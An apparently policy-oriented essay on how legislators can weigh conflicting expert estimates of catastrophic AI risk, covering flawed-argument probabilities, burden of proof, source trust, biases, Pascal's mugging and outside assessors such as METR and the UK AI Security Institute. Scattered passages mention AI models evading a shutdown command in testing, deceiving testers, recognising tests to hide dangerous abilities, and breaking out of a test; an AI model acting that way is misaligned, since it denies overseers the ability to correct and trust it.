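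The risk if the argument is flawed is even harder to estimate, because it is a prior: the risk the listener would assign without that argument. The 5% in the doom example happens to match the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but a sceptic could defend a far lower figure. The two examples also assumed very different chances of error, but only for illustration. The difference doesn't show that people who warn of doom make more mistakes.

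| Expert's claim | Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| One in a million | 30% | 1% | 0.3% |
| One in a million | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 98% |
| 99% | 30% | 5% | 71% |
| 99% | 60% | 5% | 43% |

The less a lawmaker trusts either argument, the closer the final estimate comes to the lawmaker's own prior. The rule doesn't provide that prior, so two people who start with different priors will still disagree after applying it correctly. But it makes a final estimate of one in a million, or of 99%, hard to justify for something nobody has ever observed.

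Physicists met this problem when people worried that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. The physics may well imply a probability that low, but the chance of an error somewhere in the reasoning must be vastly larger.

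Such an error occurred in the safety case for an earlier American collider, the RHIC. One influential analysis used about 30 steps to put the risk from a hypothetical substance called strange matter at less than two in a billion a year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety argument. The argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion a year, even lower than the original estimate. The conclusion held despite the flaw, so a mistake in a reassuring argument does not necessarily mean that the risk is high.

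Ord and colleagues answer several objections to their rule. One is that a mistake could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than the expert said. That is true of moderate estimates, but an estimate close to zero has almost no room to fall. Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no amount of evidence could reassure anyone. They reply that independent arguments help. Mangano's safety analysis contained three arguments: any black holes the collider made would evaporate; black holes that didn't evaporate would be unable to shed their electric charge; and if both claims were wrong, dangerous black holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in 1,000.

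An AI expert who reassures could offer several arguments, any one of which would be enough if it held. For example, the expert could argue that dangerous systems are decades away, that developers could correct them, and that society could survive the ones developers missed. But these arguments may not be independent, since an AI that was more capable than expected would weaken all three. If an expert's warning depends on every step of an argument holding, each extra step weakens it, although a second route to disaster would strengthen it.

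### Two mistakes about uncertainty

Cowen and the writer Scott Alexander argued in 2023 about what to do when nobody can foresee the future. In his essay, Cowen compares AI with fire and the printing press, whose long-term effects nobody predicted. He thinks we should respond to forecasts of AI catastrophe with "radical agnosticism", treating every specific scenario as fairly unlikely, and he recommends going ahead with AI development.

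In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander replies that Cowen's argument amounts to saying that the situation is completely uncertain, so everything will be fine. He asks readers to imagine astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would be comforted by not knowing what was going to happen. He then considers three ways to rescue the argument.

- Very few things threaten to kill everyone, so the probability should start low. Alexander replies that the answer depends on the comparison. Major inventions have never wiped out humanity, but he thinks more intelligent human species have wiped out their predecessors about a dozen times.
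- Extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes, so its chance is about 1%. Alexander objects that this assumes the outcomes are equally specific and equally likely. Anyone could lower the figure by inventing more harmless outcomes.
- People should assume that a danger is absent until someone proves it. Alexander recalls doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, when nobody had yet done the studies.

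Alexander seems right about the logic. "Everyone dies" is also not a specific scenario in Cowen's sense. If 100 distinct futures each had a 1% chance and 30 of them ended in extinction, each future would be unlikely but the total risk of extinction would be 30%.

Alexander is less fair to the rest of Cowen's essay. Cowen supports alignment research and says he has funded some. He also argues that the world is entering a turbulent period whatever happens with AI, so there is no safe, stable present to preserve, and that a pause might let China take the lead. Like Senator Budd's argument about China, these arguments are about what to do, not how likely a catastrophe is. In *Open Thread 270*, Alexander notes that Cowen had responded and that they had discussed, among other things, whether Alexander had misunderstood the essay. Even if Cowen's essay is read more charitably, a lawmaker needs some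 idea of how large the risk is before deciding that the benefits of going ahead outweigh it.

Alexander's own position also has a weakness. He writes that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, but that figure depends on how one words the question. Catastrophe gets 50% if the options are "catastrophe or no catastrophe", but a third if they are "catastrophe, stagnation or prosperity". He doesn't use the rule to reach his own 33% estimate for AI, which he says comes from long thought about the question. His broader point, that anyone who departs from 50% should offer reasons, applies to him as much as to Cowen. One commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk, AI* makes a more even-handed point, that if people really were radically uncertain, optimists should become more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic.

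The opposite mistake is to treat "we can't rule it out" as evidence of danger. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, includes an exchange that comes close to this. One participant sees no reason to be more than 90% sure that AI will develop at a survivable pace. The other complains that this argument appeals only to uncertainty, and that the disaster requires several further assumptions. The complaint is fair, because if doubt about safety were enough to justify a 10% chance of doom, the same reasoning would give every disaster that nobody has disproved a 10% chance, and the total would soon exceed 100%.

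An honest expert could say "it can't be ruled out" about almost any danger, real or imaginary, so the statement has a likelihood ratio close to 1. In evidence theory, it describes Plausibility and adds nothing to Belief. Hinton's remark about control is more useful because it concerns something developers could investigate. If they looked hard for a way to control more capable systems and didn't find one, that would be evidence of danger, though not proof.

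### Who has to prove what

When neither side can prove its case, the outcome often depends on which side has the burden of proof. In a criminal trial the prosecution has to prove guilt, while a drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. Each side of the AI dispute tends to assume that the other has the burden.

Cowen places the burden of proof on those who warn of existential risk. In the podcast episode he describes in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argues that they need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and give the state more power because of a risk that is far from certain. Narayanan and Kapoor say much the same about laws that restrict AI development. On this view, companies may keep developing AI until someone shows that the danger is real.

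*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) puts more of the burden of proof on those who reassure. It argues that the bigger the possible disaster, the less evidence a warning needs before people must take it seriously, and compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned NASA before the fatal launch. One objection is that the engineers had objective probabilities. The paper replies that they, too, lacked large statistical trials, and that officials often have to work with rough expert judgements because doing nothing is also a choice. Another objection is that a big enough imaginary disaster could then forbid almost anything. The paper replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny, but this is only partly satisfying because sceptics dispute those probabilities.

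Ord and colleagues put the burden of proof on the physicists in the collider case. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the experiment, and the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The risk of disaster if it was flawed would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had justified so low a figure. They wanted an interdisciplinary group to do more work before anyone relied on the safety report alone. The collider has since run for years without harm, which was to be expected whether the physicists' estimate was right or the risk was one in a million.

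Keeping a collider switched off means losing some scientific knowledge, but stopping AI could mean losing new medicines and a great deal of income, and might not stop another country from developing it. This makes it harder to put the whole burden of proof on one side, so it seems more sensible to let the burden depend on what each witness wants the government to do. Someone who asks for companies to report dangerous test results shouldn't need to prove that catastrophe is likely. Someone who wants a worldwide ban needs positive evidence of danger, because the ban would certainly do some harm. An expert who wants no safeguards should offer positive evidence of safety, not just point out that the other side hasn't proved its case.

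### Questions for a confident witness

A committee can put the same questions to an expert who is sure of safety and to one who is sure of disaster:

- What figure did you first write down, when was that, and what has changed it since?
- Which step of your argument are you least sure of?
- If that step turned out to be wrong, what would you then think the risk was?
- Do you have another argument that would survive if your main one failed?
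- What do you expect to see within two years that your opponents don't, and what result would make you less confident?
- Who has tried hard to find mistakes in your argument, and what did they find?

The third question is how likely an expert would think catastrophe was if their main argument failed. The committee needs this number to apply the rule for flawed arguments, but witnesses almost never offer it. An expert who puts the risk at 99% and would still say 95% without their main argument must have other reasons, and the committee should ask for them. The same goes for an expert who would stay at one in a million whatever turned out to be wrong with their argument.

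The last question follows advice from Ord and colleagues, who suggest having one team assess the risk as objectively as it can and another argue that the danger is real, with each repeatedly criticizing the other's work. For AI, a committee would also want someone to challenge the case for existential risk just as hard. Publishing each witness's answers and calling all the witnesses back two years later would give lawmakers some of the feedback that helped Sah's participants stop following confident advisers who were wrong.

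## Taking an unprecedented danger seriously

The senior House Democrat who spoke anonymously to Solender accepted that Congress needs "a better handle" on AI, but thought that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. A stranger who tells you that the Earth is flat does give you reason to doubt their directions to the station. But while this is a reasonable way to judge people, it doesn't follow that a lawmaker should ignore the prediction.

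### Why trust can fall while belief rises

*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* describes two mathematical models of how people should respond to surprising claims, one by Bovens and Hartmann and the other by Olsson and Angere. In both, the source's reliability affects how much a listener should believe the message, and the message affects how much the listener should trust the source. The models differ mainly in how they assume an unreliable source behaves.

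Suppose a lawmaker thinks a claim has a 1% chance of being true before hearing from its source, and thinks the source is 80% likely to be reliable. A reliable source raises the alarm only when the claim is true, while an unreliable one raises it half the time, whether or not the claim is true. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 such cases.

| Source | Cases | Claim is true | Warnings | True warnings |
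|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 800 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Unreliable | 200 | 2 | 100 | 1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10 | 108 | 9 |

Only 8 of the 108 warnings come from reliable sources, so trust in the source should fall from 80% to about 7%. The danger is rare, so reliable sources seldom have reason to warn, and most warnings come from unreliable ones. Belief in the claim should still rise from 1% to about 8%, because 9 of the 108 warnings are true. Sources warn in 90% of the cases where the claim is true and only 10% of the cases where it is false, a likelihood ratio of 9.

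On these figures, the Democrat could be right to trust Coxon much less and to think he is probably wrong, but should still consider the danger about eight times as likely as before. It is easy to count the claim's implausibility twice by mistake. A lawmaker who cuts trust to 7% because the claim is extreme, and then weighs the warning as if the source had been only 7% reliable from the start, will put the danger at about 1.2% instead of 8%.

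Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found experimental support for Bovens and Hartmann's model. When a source reported that an unlikely hypothesis was true, participants at first lowered their opinion of the source. In the model, a second warning can restore some of the lost trust. If another source with the same 80% rating independently gives the same warning, belief in the claim rises to 45% and trust in the first source recovers to 40%.

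Trust falls this far only if reliable sources never give false alarms. If they do so 5% of the time, trust falls only to 32%, and belief rises to 6%. The fall also depends on the listener's prior belief in the claim. Someone who starts at 20% would end with 62% trust in the source and 69% belief in the claim. Committee members who disagree about AI will therefore tend to disagree about the witnesses too, even if they all reason correctly. Likewise, a listener who is nearly certain of disaster will lose trust in anyone who says there is no danger.

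### Four reasons the danger may seem smaller than it is

Even correct arithmetic needs a starting probability, and some habits of mind may make that probability too low. One such habit is judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether letters such as K appear more often as the first or third letter of English words. Most people chose the first, because words beginning with K are easier to think of, but K is more common as the third. The study did not test policymakers, but the same habit could affect them. A lawmaker can remember floods, wars and a pandemic, but no AI catastrophe. That would also be true just before the first AI catastrophe, so the lack of examples is weak evidence about machines that nobody has built yet.

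Another obstacle is scope insensitivity, which means that people's concern does not grow in proportion to what is at stake. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) measured it by surveying 191 mostly high-ranking US federal employees from 22 agencies. Each official read about six hypothetical programmes, such as care for people with Alzheimer's disease, and chose the highest cost at which they would fund each one. Toma and Bell randomly varied how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it achieved its final goal or only a step towards it.

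If value rose in proportion to impact, a programme with 100 times the impact would be worth 100 times as much. Toma and Bell measured the relationship as an elasticity, where 1 means proportional and 0 means that impact makes no difference:

increase in value = (increase in impact)^elasticity

The officials' overall elasticity was 0.33, so they valued a programme with 100 times the impact only about 4.6 times as much. The elasticity for the number of people reached was 0.24, so they valued a programme that reached 100 times as many people about 3 times as much. A similar survey of 500 members of the public found an overall elasticity of 0.21.

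Some of this may be preference, since an official might value launching a programme whatever its size. But officials became much more sensitive to impact when they saw two versions of a programme side by side (0.59), or when a calculator showed the annual cost per person helped (0.53). Difficulty with the numbers therefore seems to explain part of the result. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* reports that officials who had used one of these aids did no better on later decisions without it.

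The respondents were officials, not legislators, and only 13% of those invited completed the survey. Many were recruited through networks of people who work with evidence, so other officials may be even less sensitive. None of the programmes concerned extinction. If concern about deaths grew at the same rate as the value officials placed on reaching more people, a disaster that killed 8 billion would worry them only about five times as much as one that killed 8 million. That is an extrapolation, but it suggests that a briefing should compare AI with other dangers instead of describing it alone. The comparison would still need a probability for each danger, and the probability for AI is disputed.

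Science fiction may also make the danger easy to dismiss. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports interviews from 2022 in which experts complained that popular stories about AI are based more on novelists' imaginations than on the technology. One cited the "Pinocchio story" of a machine like Commander Data in *Star Trek*. The interviews did not test whether films affect the judgement of policymakers or the public. A plot's appearance in fiction is hardly evidence either way. Bengio, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, points out that nuclear power and spaceflight were science fiction before they were real. Other science fiction ideas, such as time travel, have not become real.

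Many people also know AI mainly from a chatbot that has given them a bad answer, like the parliamentary staffer who told ControlAI that ChatGPT was useful only for recipes. The evidence that this keeps policymakers or the public from taking the danger seriously is anecdotal. A bad answer is good evidence about that chatbot at the time, but weak evidence about what its successors will do in five years. A brilliant answer is also limited evidence, because it shows only capability.

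### Accepting an argument without feeling its force

People can find no fault in the case for AI risk and still carry on as if they had never heard it. Joe Carlsmith, who worked on the subject for the funder Open Philanthropy, describes this in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). When someone first mentioned the danger to him at a picnic in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later decided that the argument was strong enough to take seriously, but the danger still didn't feel real. He once asked a colleague how to imagine an AI killing people, and the colleague suggested "whirling knives". He had no mental image of AI risk comparable to the burning cities he pictured when he thought about nuclear war.

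Carlsmith at first took his lack of fear as a sign that the argument might be wrong. He still thinks feelings can be informative and help protect people from clever talkers. But he now trusts them less on AI, because he has noticed them change when something he already expected happens. A friend remarked that intelligent agents would soon be living in computer simulations, and Carlsmith agreed. Some months later, researchers put 25 AI characters into a simulated town, where they held a Valentine's Day party. Carlsmith suddenly found it easier to believe that he was living in a simulation himself, although he had learned almost nothing new from the experiment.

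Yoshua Bengio had the same problem, despite having more technical knowledge than almost anyone. He read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the dangers of AI and understood the argument, but went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed. He had thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, but revised his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. Time reports that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

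Bengio thinks self-image was part of the difficulty. Researchers want to believe their work does good, so they find it painful to consider that it might be very destructive, and look for comforting arguments. A legislator who has spent years bringing AI companies to their state may feel something similar. But self-image can also keep people worried. Carlsmith writes that if the danger turns out to be a fantasy, he suspects that he and others who feared it will have been foolish, not innocently mistaken. Most people would find that hard to admit after a career spent giving warnings.

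In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) said that he had known some of the arguments but did not take them seriously until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild. If that thought made him examine evidence he had been avoiding, it improved his judgement, but if it raised his estimate directly, it was a mistake, because having a grandchild doesn't make a catastrophe more likely. His earlier account fits the first explanation better, since he says that he began to read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. Even so, Bengio and Carlsmith both ended up worried, and people who rightly resisted the argument have less reason to write about it, so we can't tell from these two accounts how often resistance is a mistake.

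### Changes of mind that a person can foresee

Carlsmith offers a way to check whether someone's estimate reflects what they already expect to happen. Today's estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by probability. In his example, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6, then still in the future, will be "scary smart". They would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their estimate today should be 42%.

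(0.8 × 50%) + (0.2 × 10%) = 42%

If the same person fails to imagine how they would react, they might guess 20% for the first case, which brings the total down to 18%. When they see the model arrive, their estimate jumps to 50%. They have learned only that something they thought 80% likely has happened, so most of that jump should have come earlier.

It follows that nobody should see more than a 1 in 10 chance that their estimate will grow tenfold, or more than a 1 in 2 chance that it will double. If someone at 1% saw a 20% chance of later reaching 10%, their average future estimate would be at least 2%, so their current estimate would be too low. Carlsmith broke this rule himself in 2021, when he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. Together, these estimates implied that on seeing such a system, he would think there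 was a 92% chance that everything would be fine. He realised that he would be far more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate.

The rule also applies to the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate in the 2022 tournament. They would have more than quadrupled it if human-level or economically transformative AI arrived by 2070, so to be consistent they had to give that event less than a 25% chance. The 2026 panel's median date of 2047 for artificial general intelligence implies better than even odds by 2070. The two groups had different members and definitions, but the contrast is a good reason to ask whether the superforecasters would still give 0.38%.

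Some increases in worry are predictable and reasonable. Carlsmith imagines a boat on a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One such waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. The passengers should therefore expect, with 80% confidence, to see no sign and to raise their estimate to 10%. Similarly, a lawmaker who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe can expect to grow somewhat more worried as it gets closer, though a jump to 50% would need other evidence.

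People who expect to feel more afraid later shouldn't always treat that fear as evidence of greater danger. A nervous flyer who knows that a crash will seem more likely after takeoff should not raise the estimate in advance. Carlsmith also warns against applying the rule too strictly to tiny probabilities, which people often invent on the spot, and thinks that someone whose old estimate was wrong should say "oops" and change it. The rule applies equally to people who expect disaster. Anyone who is 99.99% sure of it should see less than a 1% chance of their confidence ever falling even to 99%.

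Before a major model comes out, each member of a committee could write down how high they would put the risk if it evaded a shutdown command in testing, how high if it passed every test, and how likely they think each result is. If the average of the two risk estimates, weighted by those likelihoods, differs greatly from their present estimate, they should reconsider either the present estimate or what they wrote down.

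### How stories and repetition can win belief

Imagining a danger vividly helps people who worry less than the evidence warrants, but it can also frighten people about something for which there is little evidence.

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to test how well stories work on legislators, emailing more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or growing competition between the United States and China. Others offered neutral facts and fact sheets, and a third group only introduced the think tank. The researchers measured engagement by counting link clicks and webinar registrations and attendance. According to *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, expert information increased engagement by 28% compared with the plain introduction,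 and stories increased it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff had expected expertise to matter more on such a technical subject, but found the two about equally effective. Emails about ethics worked as well as emails about the economy.

The experiment measured attention, and a click doesn't show that a legislator, or the aide who opened the email, believed anything in it. None of the reported stories was about extinction, either. The result still matters to both sides of the AI dispute because it suggests that a good story can get a legislator's attention whether or not strong evidence supports it. A story about a machine that escapes its makers can do this, as can one about a rival country that wins the AI race.

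Each detail added to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to be exactly right. If a story of catastrophe has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has only an 11% chance of coming true. The total risk of catastrophe could be higher, because other routes could lead to the same outcome. One scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that books about superintelligence are vivid, which makes the subject easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean superintelligence is the greatest risk.

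Repetition can have a similar effect. Psychologists have often found that people rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before. A lawmaker who read about Coxon's warning in a dozen articles might have felt that the evidence was growing, even though the articles were all based on the same post.

Reading a few headlines seems to change people's views a little. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 members of the public, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential risk. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first and third experiments, the existential headlines raised people's ratings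 of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale, the effect was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests they ran. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so participants may have been responding partly to what looked like a trustworthy newspaper.

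Policymakers may be especially open to large claims that rest on weak evidence. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment on policymakers' recommendations, in which participants compared options whose features varied. The size of a programme's effect mattered most, along with practical and political circumstances. The evaluation method, sample size and statistical significance had little influence. This is compatible with what Toma and Bell found, because officials may respond too weakly to differences in size and still respond to size more than to the quality of the evidence. Extinction is the largest effect anyone could claim, so lawmakers who judge claims this way might give it a lot of weight without examining the evidence.

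People who already believe in the danger can also protect the belief by accepting evidence in only one direction. Carlsmith recalls a conversation in 2018 in which someone worried about AI would count experimental results as grounds for concern, but would accept only theoretical arguments as grounds for comfort. He objects that evidence has to be able to count both ways. If a model that deceives its testers would raise a person's estimate of the danger, then an equally capable model that doesn't deceive them should lower it, at least slightly.

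### Pascal's mugging

Very large stakes can make up for almost any lack of evidence, at least in an expected-value calculation. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, illustrates this with a dialogue between a man called Pascal and a robber who has forgotten his gun. The robber asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to bring back many times its value the next day. When Pascal refuses, the robber claims to have magical powers. Pascal wants to maximise his expected number of happy days, and he puts the chance that the robber has these powers and will keep any promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The robber then offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. By Pascal's own estimate, that offer is worth 100 expected happy days, while the money in his wallet is worth one.

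1,000 quadrillion days × 1/(10 quadrillion) = 100 days

Pascal would be giving up one day for an expected 100, so he hands over the wallet.

The trick works because the robber can promise as large a reward as he likes, while Pascal's probability stays the same. Pascal had reasoned better earlier, when he judged that the robber was much less likely to bring him 20,000 livres than 100. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the scene is a pub, and the mugger wants a pint of beer and doesn't rely on magic. The mugger's argument relies instead on the huge number of people who may live in the future and the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect them. A campaigner could justify almost any law in the same way, by counting enough future generations.

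Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, replies that AI risk differs from Pascal's mugging because its probability isn't tiny. He cites the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. One way to test his reply is to divide the stakes by 1,000 and see whether the argument still holds. The mugger's offer falls to an expected tenth of a day, which is too little for Pascal to hand over his wallet. A 5% chance of 8 million deaths instead of 8 billion still means 400,000 expected deaths, which any government would take seriously, so the argument doesn't depend on future generations or infinite losses.

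People have sometimes been too quick to dismiss probabilities of around 10%. Bengio quotes the physicist Leo Szilard on a disagreement with Enrico Fermi in 1939, when Fermi saw about a 10% possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would happen and take precautions. Fermi produced a chain reaction in 1942. A 10% chance is large enough to plan for, although this is a single memorable case and most things with a 10% chance don't happen.

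Bengio's reply still depends on the 5%, and the surveys behind such figures are poor measurements. A sceptic can reject the number, but a much lower one doesn't necessarily turn the problem into a Pascal's mugging. Carlsmith cites an estimate of one in five million by the philosopher David Thorstad, who now thinks even that is too high and doubts that estimating AI risk is methodologically sound. At that probability, the expected deaths among people now alive would be 1,600, which might justify a cheap safety rule but not a ban on advanced AI.

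A high risk of catastrophe also doesn't mean that a particular measure would reduce it much. If a law would cut the risk from 5% to 4.9%, it would save 8 million lives in expectation, and a lawmaker can compare that with its cost in the usual way. If a speech in an empty chamber would cut the risk by one part in a trillion, it would save less than a hundredth of a life in expectation. Anyone who calls the speech a moral emergency is again relying on enormous numbers of future people, even though the risk itself is 5%.

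The line is less clear for intermediate thresholds. Huw Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* uses commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. That may be a sensible target for engineers, but warnings would pass it too easily if it were used to decide which ones deserve action, because hardly anyone could show that the risk from a new technology was so low.

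### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics object to warnings of extinction because they think people can worry about only so much at once. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already does harm. If these critics are right, even true warnings can do damage by reducing concern about present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether headlines about existential risk distract people from AI's present harms and found no consistent evidence that they do. In all three experiments, participants worried more about present harms, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, than about extinction, even after reading about extinction. In the second experiment, the existential-risk headlines lowered people's ratings of how serious the effects of present harms would be by 0.42 points out of 10, but the drop narrowly missed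 statistical significance after adjustment for multiple tests. The larger third experiment found no such effect. In the first, the headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms.

These experiments are good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction doesn't make the public care less about discrimination or misinformation. But they included no policymakers, and they measured opinions just after people had read the headlines. Even if legislators worry about both kinds of risk, they have limited time to address them, and a committee hearing on superintelligence could take time from one on facial recognition.

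Bengio says that people have asked him to stop talking about catastrophic risks because it distracts from AI's present harms. He replies that nobody would tell campaigners to stop discussing climate change to protect the debate about child labour. He also thinks that people worried about catastrophic risks and people worried about present harms should be allies, because both want governments to oversee the companies and recent bills tend to cover both kinds of risk. Their interests do overlap on some measures, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents. They overlap less on research funding, since a grant to study loss of control can't be spent on studying biased hiring software. Critics who think a legislature is giving its time to the wrong problem could count the hearings, staff and bills it devotes to each one.

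## Relying on outside assessors and acting before the dispute is settled

Legislators who have no time to study a subject usually ask someone else to do it. The senior House Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong supported a select committee on AI, a panel of members focused on one subject, because it could "do that work for me". Delegating also gives members political cover, since they can tell voters they followed the panel's advice.

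Senator Ruben Gallego proposed such a committee in September, with members from both parties, and Representative Lieu had privately suggested one to the House Democratic leadership. Solender reported that some members feared a clash with existing committees over jurisdiction, but most of his sources thought the idea was popular. Jeffries had not decided whether to pursue it if Democrats won the House. Democrats have since won both chambers and will have subpoena power from 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues for a version that includes both chambers.

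Three representatives launched a congressional caucus focused on AI in November, according to Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026). A caucus is only a voluntary group of members, so it can't force a company to hand over documents as a committee with subpoena power could.

But most members of a select committee would be no better able to check the science than their colleagues. The House has already tried something similar. CRA's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024) describes a panel that included "an incremental approach" among its principles and recommended that Congress keep monitoring AI's effects. Less than two years later, members were again searching for answers. The task force's report clearly didn't settle whom to believe, though this doesn't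 show that its work was poor, because AI had changed a great deal in the meantime.

### Choosing the assessors

A committee would have to rely on scientists, and the choice of scientists could determine the answer. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI specialists' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', so a panel of AI specialists would probably give Congress a much higher figure than a panel of superforecasters.

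Choosing assessors is still easier than judging the science. A layperson can find out who appointed them, what evidence they were allowed to see and whether they published their disagreements. A committee could also let each side nominate experts. English civil courts sometimes order opposing experts to meet and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why. A similar statement about AI might show a committee which of the claims about capability, goals, control and severity the experts really dispute.

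However, assessors can't make the whole decision. Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) recounts a House roundtable in April at which the law professor Spencer Overton told members that constituents were looking to them, not to companies, for protection. Scientists can estimate a risk, but they have no special authority to decide how much of it the public should accept or how much to pay to reduce it.

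Four kinds of assessor are already at work or about to start.

| Assessor | Who appoints it | What it can see | How it reports disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The UK government chose the chair, and more than 30 countries and international bodies nominate an advisory panel | Mostly published research | Describes the range of expert opinion |
| UN scientific panel on AI | The General Assembly, from a list by the secretary-general | Mostly published research | Issues a joint summary each year |
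| UK AI Security Institute | The UK government | Companies' models, often before release, if the companies agree | Publishes findings as an institution |
| Auditors under the White House accord | The companies they audit | Depends on the companies and on standards still to come | Not yet clear |

More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired. They judged that current systems could not cause a loss of control but were improving at relevant abilities, such as working autonomously. They also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so testers might miss dangerous abilities. They described wide disagreement about how likely a loss of control was and did not try to settle it with a single estimate. This makes the report a good guide to the dispute, though a sceptic may object that its chair is one of the best-known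 people warning about AI. It also came out in February, five months before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test.

The UN panel has 40 members, and no more than two can share a nationality or an employer. This makes it hard for one country or company to dominate, but it doesn't guarantee a balance between people who worry about extinction and people who don't. The General Assembly excluded military AI from the panel's work and told the panel not to prescribe policy. The United States voted against the appointments, so members of Congress may find it hard to use the panel's conclusions against opponents at home.

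The UK AI Security Institute can test models itself, so it depends less on what companies choose to publish. But companies mostly grant this access voluntarily, and the institute is part of a government that wants them to invest in Britain. The institute also hosts the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, so a lawmaker shouldn't treat the two as fully independent sources when they agree.

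The accord is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before they know what standards will apply.

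Financial auditing has a similar conflict of interest, because companies pay the firms that check their accounts. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies, and required a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, to hire them. AI auditors could work under similar rules. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July bill that proposes audits and transparency reports for developers of the most advanced models.

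None of the four is both independent of the companies and entitled to see their evidence. The two international panels are the most independent but see the least evidence. The institute and the auditors can see more, but only if the companies cooperate.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

Even an assessor with unusually good access may be unable to publish what it learns. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters because an AI that helps build its successor could shorten the time people have to notice and correct a problem.

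Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks on their assessment of Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They took no payment from Anthropic, though the company gave them free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says they worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models themselves.

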